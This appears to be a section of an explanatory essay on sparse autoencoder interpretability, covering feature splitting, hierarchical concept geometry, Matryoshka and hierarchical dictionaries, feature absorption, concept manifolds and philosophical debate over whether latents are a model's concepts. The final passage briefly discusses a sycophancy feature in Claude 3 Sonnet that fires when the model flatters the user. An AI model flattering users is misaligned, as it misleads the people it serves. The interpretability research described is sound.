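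### Four kinds of split

In the most familiar kind of splitting, a latent for a category splits into latents for its subtypes. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a latent for all punctuation marks splits into separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. Every comma is a punctuation mark, and whatever distinguishes commas from other marks occurs only on punctuation.

A latent for squares that splits into "blue square" and "red square" shows the same nesting, since every blue square is a square. But circles and triangles can also be blue, so the new latents combine two independent properties, color and shape, and we learn nothing about kinds of square from the split.

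The third kind of split divides a single token by context, as with the "P" detectors and the many latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found. "The" in physics text is closer to a combination of two properties, like a blue square, than to a subtype of "the", because physics text also contains other tokens.

Finally, a dictionary can divide a continuous range into parts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found latents in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B that each respond to a limited part of a range such as years or colours. A latent for bluish greens is narrower than one for greens, but the range has no natural boundaries, so another dictionary could divide it at different points.

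A narrow latent of any kind can fire on a subset of the broad latent's inputs, so nested firing cannot distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues order latents, and combinations of latents, by which sets of inputs contain which others. They note that this order reflects the geometry of the activations and not necessarily human meaning. A better check is whether the property that distinguishes the narrow latent also occurs outside the broad one. If it does, as blue does, the narrow latent has at least two parents. This is one reason the first splits researchers mapped did not form a tree.

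### A hierarchy in the output vectors

Ordinary SAEs are unreliable evidence on this question, because their loss can remove nested latents even when the underlying features are nested. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for a hierarchy without using SAEs. They studied the model's last step, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token, called its unembedding.

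They first rescale the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. They then require that adding a vector for "animal" to the activation make animal words more probable without changing the relative probabilities of different animals. If it also made mammals more probable relative to birds, the vector would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

This requirement determines the geometry. Adding a vector ℓ to the activation changes the log-odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by

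ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

where g(y) is the rescaled unembedding of y. For the odds between any two animals to stay the same, every animal word must have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. The step from "animal" to "mammal" separates some animals from others, so it has to be at right angles to ℓ_animal:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it, and the vector for "bird" is the "animal" vector plus a different perpendicular refinement. If the "animal" vector and both refinements have equal length, and the refinements are perpendicular to each other, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

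Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories and subcategories. They estimated a vector for each concept from 70% of its words. In Gemma-2B, the remaining words scored close to 1, where 1 means a perfect member of the concept, and random words scored close to 0. The remaining words also fell to about 0 when the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words. As predicted, each parent concept's vector was nearly perpendicular to the difference between its child's vector and its own, with cosines close to zero.

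They also calculated the effect of moving an activation from "plant" towards "animal". This raised the scores of animal words by 5.1 relative to those of plant words, but changed the average difference between mammal and reptile words by only 0.06. The changes for individual pairs of mammals and reptiles varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Because the last step is linear, all these changes can be calculated from the vectors alone, whatever text the model is reading, so they do little to show how the model arrives at an animal word.

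### Would any categories give the same right angles?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same pattern for nonsense categories and for random unembeddings that don't come from a trained model. It attributes the pattern to whitening and high dimensionality.

Suppose that three tokens have perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length one. Call all three tokens "bleggs", and call the first a "lant". With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for "blegg" is the average (a + b + c)/3, and the vector for "lant" is a. The dot product of the two is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. Therefore

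blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

Although the categories are meaningless, the right angle appears because the lants are a subset of the bleggs. A real vocabulary has more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

Park agreed in a forum reply that the first version of the paper had too few baselines and that set inclusion alone produces right angles. The team therefore drew the 70% samples for parent and child independently, so the parent's sample lacked some of the child's words. The cosine moved to about −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed near zero with the real ones. The blegg example suggests why. If the vectors are perpendicular and a child has half of its parent's words, incomplete overlap between the samples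 gives a cosine of about −0.24. Real words from one category share a common component, so a sample of them can stand in for the missing ones.

The right angles alone are therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy. The shared component is much stronger evidence because it carries over to words the researchers did not use to estimate the vector.

### Can word statistics explain the hierarchy?

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but offer a simpler explanation. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. "Tree", for example, occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". Word2vec, an older method, learns one vector per word, and those vectors depend almost entirely on how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict.

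Suppose that this excess depends only on the number of steps d between two words in the tree, and falls as

f(d) = αe^(−βd)

Nava and Wyart prove that the main directions of variation among the word vectors then follow the tree from coarse to fine. Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The first direction separates no branches. The second gives plants and animals opposite signs, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. With their fitted values, α = 1.967 and β = 1.235, the variation is about 2.7 along the plant–animal direction and 1.8 along each of the two finer directions.

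They found similar directions in word2vec vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, across many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. In both cases, the directions matched the theory much better than they did for shuffled words. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, also reproduced the near-right angles that Park and colleagues had reported.

The unembeddings contain a hierarchy, but this doesn't imply that the model uses "animal" as a unit and then refines it, because text in which related words cluster together would produce the same arrangement. The model could still use an arrangement that arose this way. The theory covers only word2vec and words with a single meaning, so how a transformer acquires and uses such an arrangement remains an open question.

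Both studies also concern the model's output vectors, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to those layers and to names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", a specific case of "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart, this work found that a linear map can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a more specific one. This is closer to the evidence needed for SAEs, but finding a relation in the representations doesn't prove that the model uses it.

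### A dictionary that has to keep its general latents

Park and colleagues suggest that SAEs may have trouble separating "animal", "mammal" and "bird", because their vectors point in similar directions. The vector for "animal" and the vectors that must be added to it to get "mammal" and "bird" would be easier to tell apart. But an ordinary SAE may not learn this second set, because absorption gives it a lower loss.

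Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to remove that advantage. It takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, because it contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The latents have a fixed order, and x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m of them. The researchers choose a series of sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, the last of which is the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

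L = ‖x − x̂_m₁‖² + ‖x − x̂_m₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_m_n‖² + αL_aux

L_aux is a standard extra term that helps keep latents from going dead, and α is its weight. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, the first m₂ must do the same, and so on. The encoder runs only once, so a latent that fires in a small dictionary also fires, at the same strength, in every larger one.

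To see why a parent latent must then fire on its children's cases, take the earlier example of a parent direction p and a child direction c, both of length one and at right angles. Suppose that the parent latent comes first and that the smallest dictionary contains only this latent. When the activation is p + c, the errors are as follows:

| Behaviour on p + c | Error of smallest dictionary | Error of full dictionary | Total |
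|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent adds p, child latent adds c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent latent is silent, child latent adds p + c | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the full dictionary's reconstruction error, which is zero whether or not the parent fires with the child, so the sparsity penalty favors keeping the parent silent. Here, that silence adds an extra 1 to the loss each time the child occurs. At the penalty weight of 0.00003 that produced absorption in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the reduction in the sparsity penalty would be over ten thousand times too small to offset this.

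The new loss penalizes a parent latent much less for firing too weakly than for not firing at all. If the parent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent supplies the missing δp, the extra error is δ². For δ = 0.1, that is 0.01, a hundredth of the extra error when the parent doesn't fire.

The parent is also protected from absorption only if one of the nested dictionaries includes it but not the child. In the main experiments, the smallest dictionary had 2,048 latents. If parent and child are both among those, every reconstruction includes both, and the usual incentive for absorption returns. In the toy experiments, Bussmann and colleagues avoided this by drawing new sizes at random for each batch, but fixed sizes gave slightly better results on Gemma-2-2B. Because the smallest dictionary is narrow, training also encourages hedging, in which the parent latent mixes in some of the child's direction.

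### What the Matryoshka design gains and loses

On artificial data with a tree of 20 features, the ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when their child features were present. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing, and its directions matched the true ones, with only slight overlap.

Bussmann and colleagues also studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name but still had a latent for female names that fired on both.

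For Gemma-2-2B, they compared dictionaries of 65,536 latents with about 40 active at a time. The ordinary design was BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

These tests came from SAEBench, so the difference between the designs is more informative than the exact level of absorption. The Matryoshka SAE also did better in a test that removed the latents for one category and checked whether classifiers for other categories still worked. Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer.

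The Matryoshka SAE's poorer reconstruction is expected, since part of an ordinary SAE's advantage comes from feature splitting and absorption. It also seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. When more latents were active, Gemma predicted the next token about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from those of competing designs.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

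### Building a tree, or subtracting one latent at a time

A stricter approach builds the tree into the architecture. The hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) of Muchane and colleagues combines a high-level SAE with small "expert" SAEs at the level below. In one version trained on images, each of 361 parents has exactly 16 children. The design therefore fixes which children belong to which parent before training finds any concepts.

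*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead, using an older technique called matching pursuit. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and looks for the best match to what is left. The remainder is at right angles to the first latent's direction, so a second latent pointing almost the same way can match little of it. If the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the second can recover at most 44% of the remainder's length.

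This procedure suits the geometry that Park and colleagues predict, in which each refinement is perpendicular to its parent, but it does not rule out absorption. If the dictionary already contains a latent along p + c, that latent is the best match when both features are present, and it leaves nothing for the parent latent to reconstruct.

### Do these dictionaries find a hierarchy or impose one?

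In a Matryoshka SAE, the order from broad to narrow comes largely from the loss. The smallest dictionary reduces the loss most by learning features that explain a lot of the data. These are often common features, so it would favour them even if all features were independent. The order alone is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy in the model; the later latents must also refine the earlier ones.

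Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose seven requirements for such a hierarchy, with a way to measure each:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent stands for an understandable concept | Similarity among the images on which it fires |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
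| Children of one parent are related | Similarity between the children's most activating images |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | Share of joint firings on which this holds |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's firings with at least one child |
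| Parent and child grow stronger together | Rank correlation of the parent's activation with its strongest child's |

The last four requirements concern what happens on individual inputs, which a diagram of the hierarchy cannot show. A diagram could place "tennis racket" correctly under "tennis" even if the "tennis" latent never activated when a racket appeared. Grandien and colleagues do not treat every requirement as a strict rule. A child latent may sometimes reasonably be more active than its parent, as when an image clearly shows an egg but leaves it uncertain whether a chicken laid it.

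They trained six kinds of SAE on image representations from three models: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B. They used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to score them. Only H-SAE comes with its own tree. For the others, they linked a general latent to a specific one if the general latent fired nearly every time the specific one did.

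Even in an ordinary TopK dictionary for CLIP, about 2,100 latents, a third of the total, had a place in the graph. The children were generally more specific than their parents and similar to one another. Since nothing in TopK training encourages a hierarchy, this is better evidence that the dictionary reflects some structure in the model than a similar result from H-SAE would be. But when a parent fired, its children often did not, and their strengths did not rise and fall together.

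In H-SAE, parent and child latents fired together, as the architecture ensures. But the latents scored near random on the similarity of their images, and children were almost never more specific than their parents. An imposed tree can therefore pass tests of joint firing without organising any concepts.

The Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues improved joint firing, but most of its linked latents were broad, with no clear step from general to specific. Another Matryoshka variant, which nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size, was the only method to produce many deeper levels, with 1,147 of its 3,341 linked latents at the third level or below. Even in this variant, specificity changed most clearly between the first two levels. The matching-pursuit dictionary produced no links on CLIP because its encoder discourages similar latents from firing together. That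 result reflects both the quality of the dictionary and its mismatch with the method used to build the graph.

Some of the links reflect the model's training rather than the meaning of the concepts. In CLIP, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which look different but share an English word. Another hierarchy listed angels among the birds, probably because of their wings. These links may accurately reflect CLIP, but swimming pools and billiards are not kinds of one general concept. So a dictionary can find structure in the model that isn't a conceptual hierarchy.

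### Soft absorption

The graph is built from joint firing, so a parent that misses many of its child's cases gets no link to that child. This removes the worst cases of ordinary, or "hard", absorption. Among the remaining links, Grandien and colleagues found a second form, which they call soft absorption. Both latents fire, but the parent tends to be less active when the child is more active.

Partial absorption can cause this, because the child latent supplies more of the parent's direction as the child gets stronger, leaving less for the parent latent to add. Suppose the child latent adds 0.3 of the parent's direction for each unit of the child's strength. If the parent's strength stays at 1, the parent latent fires at 0.7 when the child's strength is 1 and at 0.4 when it is 2. Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but remained vulnerable to partial absorption, which is consistent with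 their low penalty for slightly weakening the parent latent.

The low scores could also have a cause other than soft absorption. If the strength of "tennis" in an image has little to do with how clearly a racket is visible, which is possible, even perfect latents would show a weak correlation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need an independent measure of how strongly the parent is present, such as a probe. The sizes of the graphs barely changed across three training runs, and the ranking of the methods was similar for all three image models. This suggests that the training method causes much of the difficulty, but all the evidence comes from images, so the results may differ for text.

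Grandien and colleagues conclude that hierarchical dictionaries may need less sparsity. Representing one thing in an image as a chain of general and specific concepts requires several active latents, and a tight limit on active latents makes this harder.

### Shapes instead of trees

Days, colours and temperatures do not fit a tree. Bhalla and colleagues collected activations for such concepts from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and plotted them along their main directions of variation. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness along it, and days of the week formed a loop. When they moved activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the model's predictions also changed gradually. They argue that such shapes, called manifolds, are often better units of analysis than single directions.

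In their terms, a dictionary "captures" a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. A dictionary can instead "tile" the manifold, with different latents covering different regions. In the cleanest form of tiling, which they call "shattering", the latents hardly overlap. In "dilution", many latents overlap and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

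On artificial data with 48 known shapes, the dictionary captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. It shattered them when fewer were active and diluted them when more were. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs, including Matryoshka, on Llama and found mostly dilution. Adding latents to a group kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the shape needed. Nesting dictionaries of different sizes, as Matryoshka does, therefore does not solve dilution.

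The latents for years also show that the four kinds of split can mix. Some responded to a particular decade, while others responded to the last digit, firing on every tenth year. The last-digit latents divided years by how people write them, so the dictionary had not simply cut time into intervals.

Latents that tile a shape are hard to recognise as a family. Comparing their decoder directions did not reliably group the latents for colours, days and temperature. A better method estimated, for every pair of latents, whether one makes the other more or less likely to fire, after accounting for their overall firing rates and the other latents. Latents that cover separate regions of one shape make each other much less likely to fire, so a graph that links only latents that fire together, like the one Grandien and colleagues used, would miss the connection. The method recovered groups for temperature,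 colour and political bias, and one the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

However, separate features can also produce a smooth shape when a few of them fire together. Suppose a model has seven perpendicular features, one for each day of the week. On "Wednesday", the Wednesday feature has strength 1, the Tuesday and Thursday features have strength 0.5, and the other four are inactive. The other days follow the same pattern. The two main directions of variation then contain about 81% of the variance between days, and when plotted along them, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle.

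Moving from Wednesday to Thursday would also be smooth in this model. Halfway between them, the Wednesday and Thursday features each have strength 0.75, and the Tuesday and Friday features each have strength 0.25. The plots and the gradual changes in output therefore fit both accounts, which helps explain why researchers disagree about whether the circle of days is itself a feature.

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues allows features to combine in this way, but its uniqueness theorem would not apply here. The theorem requires every combination of features, up to the allowed number, to occur in varied proportions, while the features for a given day always appear in the same three-part pattern. An SAE could reconstruct each day with one active latent for the whole pattern instead of three for the separate features. It would then have seven latents arranged around a circle, as if it had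 tiled a continuous shape.

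## Can a single feature still be called the model's concept?

Two dictionaries trained on the same model can divide its circle of days at different points. Changing a dictionary's size, sparsity or random seed also changes its latents, so the latents depend at least partly on the method.

### The argument from method-dependence

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Which concepts a model has does not depend on the settings an analyst chooses.
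2. Which latents a dictionary has does depend on those settings.
3. Therefore, the latents are not the model's concepts.

In a trivial sense, no dictionary latent is the model's own concept, because researchers train the dictionary after the model is finished and the model never uses it. The more important question is whether the latent picks out something that does belong to the model, such as a direction that later layers read.

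On that reading, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a method can determine which real items we find without creating any of them. A small-scale map leaves out villages that a larger-scale map shows, but the villages exist either way. Similarly, changing the dictionary size or seed might affect only which of the model's concepts get a latent.

But maps also have grid squares. Moving the grid changes every square, and the edges of a square match nothing on the ground, but a square can still be accurately described as mostly forest. If latents are like grid squares, their labels can be accurate and useful even though the model has no such units. Latents change with the method used to find them, but that alone doesn't show whether a latent is more like a village or a grid square.

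If two dictionaries have latents that stand for different things, they can't both be the complete list of the model's concepts. So a researcher who has trained only one dictionary can't assume it is that list.

### Which findings fit selection?

Selection explains why Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries cover rarer chemical elements. It also explains why about 70% of the latents in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match at every larger size. Paulo and Belrose found latents that had convincing labels but appeared in only one of their runs, and selection explains this too, since a dictionary with limited room could miss a real feature by chance.

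Selection can explain their finding that larger dictionaries overlap less between runs, even though a larger dictionary should miss fewer features. Suppose a model has 1,000 common features, which every run finds, and 100,000 rare ones, and each run fills its remaining latents with rare features at random. Two runs with 2,000 latents would share about half of them, nearly all common features. With 20,000 latents, the overlap falls to about 23%, because common features make up a much smaller part of each dictionary. It then rises to about 50% at 50,000 latents and 100% at 101,000.

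So if selection from a fixed stock of features fully explains the differences between runs, the overlap should eventually recover. Paulo and Belrose saw only the decline. They also counted how many latents remained unique to one run as they added more runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted better than one that falls to zero. With a finite stock, the count should eventually fall to zero, but nine runs are too few to show where the curve ends.

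The SAE's training loss explains why it learns "blue square" latents, divides a circle into arcs, and leaves gaps in general latents through absorption, whether or not the model has matching units. Selection doesn't explain any of these cases.

This doesn't show that the model lacks the unit. An SAE could learn an Einstein latent both because the model has a unit for Einstein and because a combined latent reduces the sparsity penalty. But if the penalty would have produced the latent even without the unit, the latent is weak evidence for the unit. Method-dependence is therefore better evidence about how far to trust a latent than about which concepts the model has.

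### Is there a fact about the grain?

The argument also assumes that a model has a definite set of concepts. When two dictionaries fit a model's activations equally well, the choice between them may be underdetermined, meaning that researchers don't yet have the evidence to show which one matches the model's units. More evidence can resolve this. The choice may instead be indeterminate, meaning that no evidence could favour either dictionary because there is no fact about which one is right.

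Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data gave a clear case of underdetermination, because the SAE could not reliably find 20 directions that the researchers had placed in a plane. A plane that activations fill evenly is a better candidate for indeterminacy, but even then the activations alone can't show whether the choice of axes is indeterminate. Later layers might read the plane along three particular axes, which would make those axes a fact about the model. If later layers only ever rotate the plane as a whole, nothing in the model makes one choice of axes correct.

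Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this kind of research with a philosophical project called radical interpretation. In David Lewis's 1974 version, an interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl and must work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed only facts about behaviour. Researchers who study an open language model are close to the position Lewis imagined, since they can read every weight and activation. If a question about the model's concepts is still open once all those facts are known, its answer is indeterminate, but if it is open only because researchers have examined a single layer, the answer may just be underdetermined by the evidence they have.

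The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that some questions about reference remain open even then. Suppose a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit parts", and either would fit everything the speakers do, given suitable changes to the rest of the translation. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which one the word refers to.

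The parent and child features in Peng and colleagues' theory raise a similar problem. Many pairs of directions for mathematics (the parent) and algebra (the child) give the same activations, so later layers compute the same results whichever pair an analyst picks. The model can therefore represent algebra even if no single direction is its concept of algebra.

In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is a second simple concept or a variation on "dog". He doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. But a model can represent both dogs and greyhounds, so latents for the two conflict only if someone claims that the model builds one concept out of the other.

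Daniel Dennett's account of real patterns suggests how different descriptions of the same data can both be accurate. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every data point. One person might use a simple pattern that leaves many exceptions, and another a more complicated pattern that leaves few, and neither would be wrong. By this standard, a dictionary of 4,000 latents and one of 131,000 could both describe real patterns in the same model. A dictionary with a separate latent for every training example could not, because it would be as long as the data. Dennett's account helps defend the claim that a latent tracks something in the model, but not the stronger claim that the model computes with that latent as a unit.

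### Latents as useful descriptions

One response, recommended by Paulo and Belrose, is to treat an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of looking for the correct dictionary. They describe the search for features as a search for useful categories, which researchers can divide further. Leask and colleagues give similar advice for tasks such as steering a model or removing knowledge from it.

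A latent can fail at the task someone chose it for, so the choice of latents isn't arbitrary. Latents also reflect more than the researcher's purposes, since some recur between runs, but almost none do when GPT-2's weights are random.

The drawback of treating latents only as useful descriptions is that the descriptions may be incomplete. Paulo and Belrose trace part of the interest in SAEs to a hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and then check, for example, that the model will never lie. On this view, researchers can't rely on such a check, because another dictionary might contain a relevant feature that theirs lacks.

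### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith calls the view behind that hope the strong feature hypothesis. It assumes that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions in its activations, and that each of these directions has a single meaning that a person can understand on its own. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind when he wrote the essay, accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but he doesn't think it follows that a complete catalogue is possible.

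Some directions could be important without representing anything in the text. A network might use one to count how many times it has repeated a step, like a loop counter in a program. The passages that activate such a direction would be little help in interpreting it, because its meaning depends on the procedure that uses it.

Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use can vary. When he studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found latents that carried information about whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents seemed to have a more specific role in the passages that activated them most strongly. A latent that looks narrow when judged by those passages may therefore still have a general role in a particular computation, which complicates the evidence on splitting.

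His other main argument, taken from Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess player who represents the board in memory still has to use that memory to choose a move. If each choice required consulting a further representation, the process would never end, so at some point the player has to follow a rule without looking it up. AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it came out better in a search through many possible continuations. Parts of the program may represent how strong a position is, but the reasons for the choice may not be explicitly represented anywhere.

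In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and said the hypothesis was wrong. He thought any version in which features explain understanding fails because it leads to a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something still has to explain how the feature understands it. He also wrote that SAEs are more useful for exploration and approximation than for finding a model's true variables.

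The chess example shows that knowledge without an explicit representation is possible, but not that language models handle any particular concept this way. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. One reader doubted that current experiments could distinguish between the hypothesis being false and it being true with features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the feature model would count against the hypothesis, and cited work on multidimensional features. The best-known example, the circle of weekdays, is now weaker evidence because separate features for each day could also produce it.

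Smith's arguments are a serious problem for a researcher who wants to show that a model has no worrying representations or behaviours, because the model may have tacit knowledge. That possibility doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to find one example of a worrying representation.

### When a latent has gaps

Absorption is a separate problem that affects how to interpret a latent even within a single dictionary. Chanin and colleagues showed that the model still used the first letter of "short" when the "starts with S" latent failed to fire on it. The latent therefore does not fire on every word its label covers, but this is no reason to think that the model lacks the concept.

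A model can have a concept even if its dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, could name London boroughs for which its largest dictionary had no latent.

Inferring a concept from a convincing label is also risky, because the passages that activate a latent don't include the cases it misses. Anyone who claims that a latent is the concept "starts with S" should therefore also test its recall.

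Philosophers face a related problem in saying what a mental state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies Jerry Fodor's version, the "disjunction problem", to neural networks. Suppose dogs activate some state in an animal's brain, and so do horses seen in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes activate in error, or it might correctly represent "dog or horse in poor light". Listing what activates the state doesn't show which is right. The same question arises when activations are missing. A latent that activates on words starting with S, but not on "short", might represent "starts with S" imperfectly or "starts with S, except for 'short'" exactly.

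Landau and Keren think the answer depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state. To support a strong claim about representation, researchers would have to identify which part of the system carries the content, show how it contributes to success and failure at a task, and explain its causal role.

By these requirements, the S latent is a poor candidate for the concept, because later layers take the activation as input, not the latent. The S direction in the activation is a better candidate, since the model used it even on "short". On this view, the latent is a tool for detecting the direction, and absorption is a flaw in that tool. The latent's failure to fire on "short" is therefore a measurement error rather than a mistake by the model.

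### Concepts as families of latents

A single direction can't represent every concept. If the circle formed by the days of the week is a real unit, representing it takes at least a plane, and other concepts may need a group of latents with related functions. Zhang and colleagues' theory gives conditions for representing a concept with one latent and with several together.

Researchers already use groups of features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder that had 30 million features. They drew attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the model's answer. They grouped features by hand into "supernodes" when the features had related meanings and similar roles in the graph.

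One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the Dallas features activated a group for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group in the model itself, the Texas group weakened but the "say a capital" group was largely unaffected. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

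This is good evidence that the model used something like the concept of Texas as an intermediate step, and it doesn't depend on finding a single Texas feature. If a larger dictionary split one feature in the group into five, the researchers could include all five. They also chose the groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

However, a group of features also depends on the method. Which features are included depends on the researcher and the prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their simplified diagrams as subjective. They obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Intervening on a whole group also can't show that every member belongs to it, since a few features could produce the entire effect.

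*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) describes a way to make grouping less dependent on one person's judgement. A language model used descriptions of the features to sort them into groups, called supernodes. These scored as well on automated interpretability measures as supernodes made by people. On questions about capitals, the method recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

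Grouping latents by their descriptions could still miss cases of absorption, because the description of the latent that absorbed the S of "short" would not suggest that it belongs in a "starts with S" group. To catch these cases, researchers have to choose group members by their directions or effects as well as their descriptions.

### Are features the basic parts of meaning?

Some readers of SAE research treat features as the parts from which a model builds meanings. For them, the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod (2026) argues against this view in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*.

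An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, but this doesn't make the features parts of the activation's meaning. Grindrod uses an analogy to answer the argument that they must be the activation's parts because they can rebuild it. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and one could use the same column to rebuild several words. From the shared columns, one could learn something about the font and the cutting, but nothing about what the words mean.

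The analogy defeats the quick argument. But unlike with strips of paper, people can often say what a feature responds to, and changing the feature can alter the model's output predictably, as in the Texas example. Grindrod accepts that interpretable features give the view some support, so he also looks at what features are like.

Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Only four features contribute noticeably, and they respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs connected with the body. The "grow" feature already supplies most of the word's meaning, leaving little for the others to add. Grindrod also sampled 25 features from Gemma-2-2B and found descriptions such as roofing materials and the "namespace" keyword in computer code, which seem too specific to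 be basic parts of other meanings.

Absorption and composition strengthen Grindrod's case. Absorption can make a general latent for women's names exclude "Lily", and composition can produce a single latent for "blue square". In both cases, the dictionary has moved away from general building blocks. Grindrod concludes that sparsity is an imperfect proxy for meaning. Matryoshka SAEs reduce both problems, but even their more general features did not clearly look like basic meanings in his sample.

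Grindrod also discusses, but does not resolve, a difficulty that Fodor called the residuum problem. If the meaning of "red" includes "coloured", it should be possible to remove "coloured" and keep whatever distinguishes red from other colours. But anything that fits the remainder would already be coloured, so the remainder doesn't seem to be a possible meaning, and "coloured" seems redundant. Features make this harder because they come in degrees, and it is unclear what halving the "royal" part of "king" would mean.

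Suppose a model represents red things by p + c, where p is the direction for the parent feature, colour, and c is the remainder. Researchers can calculate c by subtracting p, but no text contains c without p, so no list of passages could give c a meaning separate from red. An absorbing latent along p + c represents red as a whole, which is arguably the more natural concept. The dictionary is still faulty, because its colour latent then fails to fire on red things.

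Grindrod suggests placing features on the same level as words, as meaningful units related to one another by similarity. He doesn't deny that features are concepts, so a latent could still be the model's concept of salt, or of Einstein, even if no word's meaning is built from it. His argument doesn't depend on the conclusion of Leask and colleagues about canonical units, which he sets aside as too preliminary.

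### Features that are not concepts

Even a latent that fires in every case it should might not be a concept. Chalmers discusses a sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model flatters the user. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept. The feature might therefore correspond to a disposition to flatter, although the model could also have an explicit goal of flattering the user.

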